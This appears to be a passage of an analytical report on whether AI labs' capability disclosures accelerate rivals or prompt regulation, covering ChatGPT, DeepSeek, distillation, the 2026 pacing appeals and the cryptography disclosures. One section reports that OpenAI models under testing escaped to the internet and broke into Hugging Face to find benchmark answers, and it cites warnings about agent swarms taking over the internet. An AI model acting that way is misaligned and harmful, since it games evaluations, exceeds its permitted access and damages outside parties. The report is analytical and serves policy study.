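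The news was the ChatGPT product and its popularity, and Google would have learned very little about either from a paper listing ChatGPT's test scores. ChatGPT probably set off Google's response, since the press was already reporting the company's code red more than six weeks before Microsoft announced the Bing chatbot. The Justice Department argued instead that Google's hesitation ended when Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public. Those plans may have affected Google's launch date.

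People at Google disagreed about whether the company had rushed Bard's launch. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president, acknowledged in court that Bard had given a wrong answer at its unveiling but denied that Google had rushed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). TechYes' *Google rushed bard announcement report* quoted an employee who thought Google had pushed Bard to market "in a panic". It also reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, had warned staff in December about the "reputational risk" of releasing an AI tool too early.

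Pichai said in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). He added that the technology still had a lot of issues and that people would not have accepted it from Google at the time. As Google's chief executive, he has reasons to make a rival's lead sound short, but few people were in a better position to know.

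His account also makes this the clearest case of a rival becoming less cautious as well as faster. Google released a chatbot within about four months of ChatGPT, although its executives had recently considered the technology unready. The risks they mentioned were wrong or toxic answers and damage to Google's reputation, which are much less severe than the catastrophes in the formal models.

The roles reversed three years later, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red on 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He delayed advertising and other projects to put more people and resources into improving ChatGPT, and told employees that a new reasoning model would come out the following week. OpenAI had already tested that model against Gemini 3, so Google's launch could have changed the model's release date but can't explain why OpenAI built it.

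Gemini 3 had strong benchmark results, but Google's app had also reached 650 million monthly users, and OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. Goldman reports no cut to safety testing. The memo is relevant to Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, because OpenAI still had resources to move in late 2025. However, it moved them from advertising to a consumer product, which may have done little to speed up its most advanced research.

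### Reasoning models and DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published test results and described the approach in general terms, but withheld the training details and the model's raw reasoning.

An academic group began trying to reproduce o1 on the day it came out. By 8 October 2024 they had trained a model on 327 examples that included mistakes and backtracking as well as correct solutions, and it beat conventionally trained models by more than 8% on a mathematics benchmark. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1's preview, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot published papers on models that rivalled o1. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 74.4% for o1.

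The academics were clearly responding to o1, because they described their project as a replication of it. O1's effect on the two companies is less clear. The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* noted that the second paper appeared within hours of the first and compared this to OpenAI and Google trying to pre-empt each other's launches, but the host didn't know whether rivalry explained the timing. Both companies could have succeeded at about the same time because they were reacting to o1, or because they were drawing on the same earlier research, such as the finding, made independently several times in 2020, that language models do better when they reason step by step.

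DeepSeek's R1 then became capability news for American labs. DeepSeek published the method and let anyone download the weights, and the model's low cost unsettled stock markets. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* reported that Altman called R1 "impressive", said a new competitor was invigorating, and promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases.

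Executives rarely say so plainly that a rival has made them go faster. But Altman was posting on social media while investors were wondering whether OpenAI's lead was worth anything, and they wanted to hear a promise of faster releases. OpenAI's release schedule from before 20 January would show whether he moved any releases forward and by how much. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether he was reacting to R1's test scores, its published method, its price or the fall in the markets.

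DeepSeek's openness also helped outside scrutiny. R1 later went through peer review at *Nature*, and the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add details about the training data and safety. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it is very hard to evaluate the risks of such systems if developers don't share much of the process.

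### Learning from a rival's outputs

A company can also learn from a competitor that discloses nothing, if it has access to the competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers (distillation).

Distilling a model can take far less technical skill than working out how it was trained. Academics trying to reproduce OpenAI's o1 found that a base model trained on tens of thousands of examples distilled from o1 could outperform o1-preview on the AIME.

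OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had proof DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". In Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, instead credited DeepSeek's own new ideas and the published work it had built on, though DeepSeek could have relied on these and also distilled OpenAI's models.

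In September 2026 three US security agencies made the accusation much broader. They said six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had distilled American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

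If the accusations are even partly right, some of the catching up that people attribute to disclosure actually comes from selling access. Competitors could distil a released model even if the lab published no test scores or forecasts. If the lab instead published scores for a model that nobody outside could use, competitors would learn what was feasible but would have no outputs to train on. Limiting access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, makes distillation harder even when the lab announces the model's abilities publicly.

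### Published measurements in late 2026

In the most recent exchange of capability news, which involved no new product, METR published an assessment on 5 November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute more quickly, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself.

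Anthropic let METR publish the result but redacted much of the explanation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. The company evidently thought revealing its methods would speed up rivals more than revealing its rate of progress would.

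OpenAI published its perplexity chart on 22 November, and Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December, so the labs visibly responded to measurements by publishing more of them. They may also have been speeding up, but changes to budgets and training runs take months to show from outside, and DeepMind's reaction to GPT-3 took far longer. It isn't clear that the METR report prompted OpenAI's chart, since both companies were already calling for coordinated pacing and had their own reasons to publish evidence for it.

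### The missing comparison

No one can observe what rivals would have done without ChatGPT or GPT-3, so the closest substitutes are estimates from people who were involved. These range from a few months to about a year. Pichai thought Google would have launched a chatbot a few months later without ChatGPT. The central estimate of GPT-3's effect was six months, while a researcher at an AI safety lab put its effect on other labs at about a year. The ChatGPT and GPT-3 estimates aren't directly comparable, because a company can launch an existing chatbot much sooner than it can develop a new kind of model.

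The episodes are also a biased sample. They are famous largely because rivals reacted, while capability news that everyone ignored leaves few records. Scott's admission that he had dismissed the game-playing systems is valuable because it records a case of indifference. If such indifference is common, a list of code reds will greatly overstate how strongly rivals react to the average announcement.

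The evidence shows that particular companies changed particular plans after seeing what a rival could do. It is strongest for Google in 2022, where a court's finding that the company sped up matches the chief executive's account. The evidence also shows which facts worried executives, mostly rivals' successful products and their own companies' failure to keep up. It can't show how much labs' talk about capabilities sped up the field as a whole, because no episode separates the effect of talking from the effects of selling products and publishing research.

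A better test would compare labs that learned the same thing at different times. If one lab had heard about GPT-3 privately months before the paper came out in May 2020 and another had not, comparing their budgets before and after publication would show how much the public news affected spending. Companies hold those records, and so far outsiders have seen them mainly when a court required it.

A lack of money has rarely prevented a company from responding. In his later remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) found that generative AI companies have access to a lot of capital. Shortages of chips and skilled staff may limit them more. In Rethink Priorities' study, access to computing power was the main obstacle for developers trying to match GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. An announcement can therefore persuade many companies to race even though only a few can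 go faster.

### Forecasts as reasons to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that a short timeline is a reason to race. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after and to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to protect its labs' secrets from China and keep a healthy lead, partly so that it would have time to be careful at the most dangerous stage.

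Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, because in the model a leader with a larger known gap takes more precautions. But besides an early date, the argument assumes that going faster widens the lead. That is doubtful if Chinese companies can distil each new American model, because American labs that speed up would then speed up their competitors too. Someone who accepts the 2027 date could just as reasonably conclude that the United States should secure its model weights, or start negotiating with China at once.

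Some evidence suggests that the idea of a race to AGI reached policymakers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, though the recommendation did not itself provide any funding. Aschenbrenner's essays had appeared five months earlier and may have contributed, but the commission's job is to monitor competition with China, so it might have reached the same conclusion without them.

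OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a different kind of timeline statement because the company is trying to meet it. The Indian Express describes it as a target for an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment. The target presumably shapes OpenAI's own hiring and spending. There is no document like Scott's email that shows an executive at Google or Anthropic changing a plan because of the date. Engineers at rival companies may have learned more from METR's finding that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress.

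A forecast can also affect a race by keeping a lab from changing its plans. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American labs and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. If a lab decides not to pause because of that fear, it carries on as before, and no memo or budget shows the effect. Evidence of it would have to come from people who were present when the lab considered pausing.

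People who believe timelines are short can draw opposite conclusions about whether to race. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and argued for coordinating to slow the race. Aschenbrenner also expected an intelligence explosion, but wanted his country to reach it first. They disagree about whether rivals can be persuaded to stop, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't settle that.

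### Christiano's case for measuring in public

In 2023 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing information about what AI models can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He was writing at the request of the centre's evaluations team, which later became METR. He wanted evaluators to share test tasks, results and detailed descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses. He was also willing to share small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results.

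Christiano worried mainly that people would underestimate AI. A lab that does so may protect its model too weakly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be a major reason for governments to act. Engineers who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so he thought published results would mostly inform everyone else.

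He accepted that publication would cause some acceleration, but thought the cost was smaller than it looked. Investment that arrives early uses up easy improvements and makes later growth harder. Suppose that speeding up by one day now gives back *g* days later, when AI is more powerful, and that each of those later days is worth *v* times as much for safety work. The net effect, measured in present days, is

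gv − 1.

For work on language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, Christiano guessed that *g* was about 0.5. He thought *v* was probably about 2 for technical research and higher for policy. With *g* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the gain and the loss cancel out. He was sympathetic to values of *g* from 0 to 0.9, which at *v* = 2 give anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

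The result depends heavily on which kind of progress speeds up. Christiano noted that *g* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day just brings powerful AI a day closer. His argument works best for neglected areas that would have attracted investment soon anyway. Agents are no longer neglected, so evaluators who publish results about them today probably can't count on recovering half of each day.

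Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times the harms. The historical cases give mixed support to his view that insiders have little to learn from it. Google understood chatbots well before ChatGPT came out in 2022, but in 2020 DeepMind and Google apparently had not grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Christiano was writing after GPT-4, when every large lab knew that scale worked, so his view may hold for most benchmark results but not for the occasional real surprise.

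Christiano also liked agents because they worked in steps that people could read and check. One commenter objected that developers would increasingly train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Reports that OpenAI's Astra does part of its reasoning without words lend some support to this objection. Another commenter observed that someone could reject Christiano's optimism about agents and still agree that evaluators should publish their results, because the value of public understanding doesn't depend on that optimism.

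The second commenter worried instead that labs might compete for the best score on published tests of dangerous capabilities to prove that they had the most capable model. The commenter wasn't sure that this would be bad but suggested, as a precaution, that evaluators publish only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluations team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

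Publishing only the highest score, without naming the lab that achieved it, would show the public what AI can do without ranking the labs. A lab that knew its own score was lower would still learn that another lab was ahead. Regulators would not learn which lab needed the stronger safeguards. Evaluators could give them the full results privately, but the public would then have to rely on the regulators' judgment.

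Labs already compete over ordinary benchmarks. Mehta found "constant jockeying for a lead in quality" among AI companies, and Altman promised employees in his code red memo a model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. A high score on a test of hacking or escaping human control is more awkward to advertise, because it could attract regulators as well as customers.

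## What governments and defenders did after disclosures

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI was testing them with their usual refusals weakened. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in about a week before more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs published a joint appeal to Washington (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

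### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and the chief scientist of Meta AI signed it. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

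The statement gave outsiders few new facts, but it showed how many senior people at competing companies would sign it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, said he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can each stop, a firm's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to stop too. A signature from the rival's chief scientist is some evidence that the rival would stop, though signing is easy.

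The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder noted that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

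Politicians responded quickly. On 4 August, Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition and called for mandatory rules, citing break-ins by both OpenAI and Anthropic models (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). On 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The link to disclosure is explicit in both cases because the politicians gave the incidents as their reason. But neither statement is a law, and the state sponsors already favoured regulation.

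### Amodei's essay

Warnings from inside the labs became blunter in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about the speed of development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar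 faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world and researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models are good subjects for safety research, so he expected an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly. His plan had three steps:

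1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei also argued in the essay for keeping the United States ahead through tighter controls on chip exports and stronger action against distillation, and thought a wider lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits with China. A Chinese official could reasonably have read this as a plan to slow down only after the United States had won.

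### Support and opposition

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. The next day he said that labs needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path and promoted his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would develop tests and work with federal agencies. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with theirs, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Musk had endorsed no particular policy and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

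OpenAI had slowed down a little by then. It had paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks before a limited release, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while it added safeguards. Axios reported that the Hugging Face break-in had prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. Amodei's essay can't have caused the pause, which had already begun. OpenAI also knew about the break-in before the public did and might have paused even if it had kept the incident secret.

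President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and wanted companies to lead on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days before the essay that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

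These reactions show how a warning can strengthen the case for racing, because if AI is powerful enough to take over the internet, it is also worth having before rivals do. But Trump, Johnson and Bessent had all favoured competition with China before they read any essay by Amodei, so reading one probably didn't change their views much.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted developers to go "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since a lab can lose control of its models without ending the world, but his tone had become less cautious.

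### Are the warnings hype?

Critics have accused the labs of issuing warnings to sell products, attract investors or get rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to Anthropic's commercial position when Amodei wrote the essay. The company was preparing to go public, telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and beating OpenAI. A slowdown that everyone had to join would have preserved its lead.

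Huang said that labs were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the request for relief from competition law and called the leading labs "a cartel by any other name". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, suspected that the labs had a legal motive, because they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

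The most awkward evidence for the labs may be their lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, said technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but this doesn't answer the charge about audits. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios that the company didn't have that policy yet.

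One reply to the critics is that the labs' warnings have hurt their own interests, but some of these sacrifices look small. Altman said on the day of the essay that an OpenAI stock market listing that year would be "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* noted that the company's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, so Altman may have given up very little. Outlook India reported that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft filing for its own listing, and Anthropic went ahead with a public filing in October. OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence of sacrifice, since a model earns nothing while it is delayed.

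Coxon's resignation is even better evidence, at least of sincerity. He gave up his job at Anthropic and criticised the company in public, which is hard to explain as marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He also admitted that Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe.

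The objections are also hard to reconcile. The legal motive Sacks alleges makes sense only if the models could enable a damaging attack, in which case the warning is true. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reported that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant it as an insult to their business sense, but it is also a reason to doubt that they were acting out of greed. The critics have interests too. AI-related stocks fell on the first trading day after the essay because a slower build-out would need fewer chips, and Nvidia sells most of its chips to people building AI.

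Mixed motives don't show whether a warning is true, so it makes more sense to judge each claim separately. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, and METR investigated it. Amodei's forecast about a swarm taking over the internet rests largely on his own judgment, and nobody can check it until some time between March and September 2027. His policy proposals deserve the most suspicion, because a rule could make AI safer and still favour Anthropic. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, which is why he doesn't want the competitors to write the rules.

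Fair or not, the suspicion had practical effects, because officials who don't understand why a company wants regulation have a reason not to act on what it tells them. Vice President JD Vance found it "a bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026).

### What governments did about pacing

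The American government had the means to act in September. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the government had already temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump had issued an executive order on AI in June, before the July statement. Nvidia, despite Huang's views, joined five other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in the same month as the essay. The timing suggests the warnings may have helped, but timing alone is weak evidence, and the accord has no penalties. By early December, AI companies were in talks with the US government about coordinated control of AI, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

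The link is better documented in Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributed his view to recent conversations with lab leaders and with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Two days earlier, Burnham had asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research.

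He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four parts:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

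The second and third of these would make disclosure an international obligation. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. In the letter, the institute said it was highly uncertain but believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

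Three things complicate the claim that the labs' disclosures produced this proposal. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported that Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. The institute has its own staff and tests, so he didn't depend on what the companies said. And a cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, which might have prompted him to act even without Amodei's influence. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that he believed the attackers had used AI, and that he said Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

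The compact is still a proposal. Burnham hopes to secure it at a summit in November 2027, after the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning have passed. The British budget has already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of that sum will pay for oversight of the labs.

### Telling governments first about weak cryptography

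On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries over the previous months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

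Defenders already had a remedy in post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the US versions of these standards. Defenders therefore needed to replace old systems sooner, and they could start without knowing what was wrong with them. This makes the case unusually favourable to partial disclosure. A hospital that can't find out exactly which of its systems are at risk would still get much the same advice, which is to list everything that uses the older cryptography and start replacing it.

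On 2 December, before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone who runs or supplies the most sensitive government systems to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement the same day that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, but called on government and industry to upgrade quickly, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the two labs, publicly supported the agencies.

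The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. This is the strongest answer to the hype objection in any of these cases because a government agency with its own cryptographers vouched for the finding, though the public still has to trust that agency.

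The companies say that the US government was referring to their discoveries in its announcement of 2 December, which makes the link from private disclosure to official action fairly firm. It is harder to say how much the disclosure changed. The United States already required new commercial products for national security systems to support the newer cryptography from 2027, and planned by 2030 to retire older systems that couldn't, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Trump had also signed an order on the subject in June. The NSA gave other reasons for urgency, including progress in quantum computing and the likelihood that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. Part of the internet had also already switched. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said on 1 December that 73% of the human traffic reaching its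 network had post-quantum protection, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

The clearest change was at the two labs, which brought forward their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems finishing earlier. Britain's official timetable asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The two companies that know the details therefore plan to finish about eight years before that deadline. They are probably more attractive targets than most organisations and probably find the work easier, but a bank might still reasonably bring its own date forward after seeing the gap.

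However, the labs were acting on their own findings, so their faster switch is better evidence for the value of the knowledge than for the value of sharing it. If a bank or a software maker brought its own date forward because of the warnings, that would be evidence that disclosure worked. Nobody could have finished such a project by the day of the companies' statement, three days after the NSA's call.

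Secrecy also caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and both MeriTalk and Infosecurity Magazine linked the NSA's call to them. The companies later said the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers. One security executive thought the call was a response to a rumour about AI breaking a widely used encryption method. For three days, system owners who followed the news could have concluded that the newer standards were the weak ones and delayed the switch the NSA wanted.

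The announcement may have helped attackers a little. A hostile government that had doubted whether AI could find such weaknesses now knows that it can, and that two labs did so independently. The companies argued that American labs aren't the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, staying silent would have given defenders little extra time. The companies withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms, so attackers would still have to work out where to look.

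### Laws that require labs to publish

In these cases the companies largely chose what to say and when. Lawmakers in several places have tried to make some disclosure compulsory, partly because companies had not reliably kept voluntary promises. In 2023 leading labs promised the Biden administration that they would publish reports on all significant new models. But as Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* recounted in 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Until Google published its results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

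California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier labs to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risks are those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a lab releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators. The lab may redact trade secrets and security details but must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

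New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and makes less information public. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risk. Under all three, companies also report serious incidents to officials, mostly in confidence.

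There is little evidence so far that regulators have used what companies publish under these rules. SB 53 is less than a year old, and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect. Their sponsors' September statement is about AI agents hacking real companies, and OpenAI announced its own incident within weeks. Prosecutors, journalists and employees could still use a published framework later to compare what a lab does with what it said it would do.

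SB 53 doesn't require a lab to publish a report until it releases a model, which is an important gap for anyone worried about internal models. The state receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public doesn't. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends earlier disclosure. He told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that people have longer to prepare.

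### What the California experts recommended

Before SB 53 became law, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and no settled norms about what companies should reveal. The group wrote that the public knew too little about subjects including safety practices, testing before release and effects after release. They argued that more transparency would improve accountability, competition and public trust.

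The group's motto was "trust but verify", and it considered published information only a first step. Outsiders also need ways to check that information, so the group recommended protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent evaluators. It also recommended a system for reporting harm after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, requires published frameworks and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require independent audits.

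Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so they relied on history, simulations and comparisons with consumer products and energy. The lack of such a science limits what a duty to publish can achieve, because a company can honestly publish a test result without anyone knowing what it means. Transformer quoted an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its tests of whether the o1-preview model could help make biological weapons, but who couldn't tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk and doubted that OpenAI could either.

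A reader of the Transformer article complained that calls for transparency had become "something of a mantra". The reader wrote that everyone wants accountability and early warning without leaks to rival labs or hostile states, but few people explain how to share test results safely or run an audit under a confidentiality agreement. To address this problem, the California group recommended starting with policies that generate evidence, and adjusting details such as the thresholds for who must report as officials learn more.

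### Why Amodei wanted more than transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), three months before his call for pacing, Amodei explained why Anthropic had supported transparency laws and why it no longer thought them sufficient. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Under transparency laws, companies would publish their tests and report incidents, and legislators could later use that information to write narrow rules for the dangers that turned out to be real. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois for this reason.

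By June he thought the dangers had become clear enough to justify regulating frontier AI roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism.

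His account of how the evidence arrived gives little support to the laws themselves. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws Anthropic had announced voluntarily. He credited that model with proving that AI had become strategically important, and thought policymakers had grown more willing to act in the preceding months. That supports the idea that disclosure can prepare the way for regulation, but this disclosure was not required by law, and it came with a demonstration that software companies could check. A compulsory framework document would probably have made less of an impression. The laws may matter more when a company has bad news it would rather not disclose.

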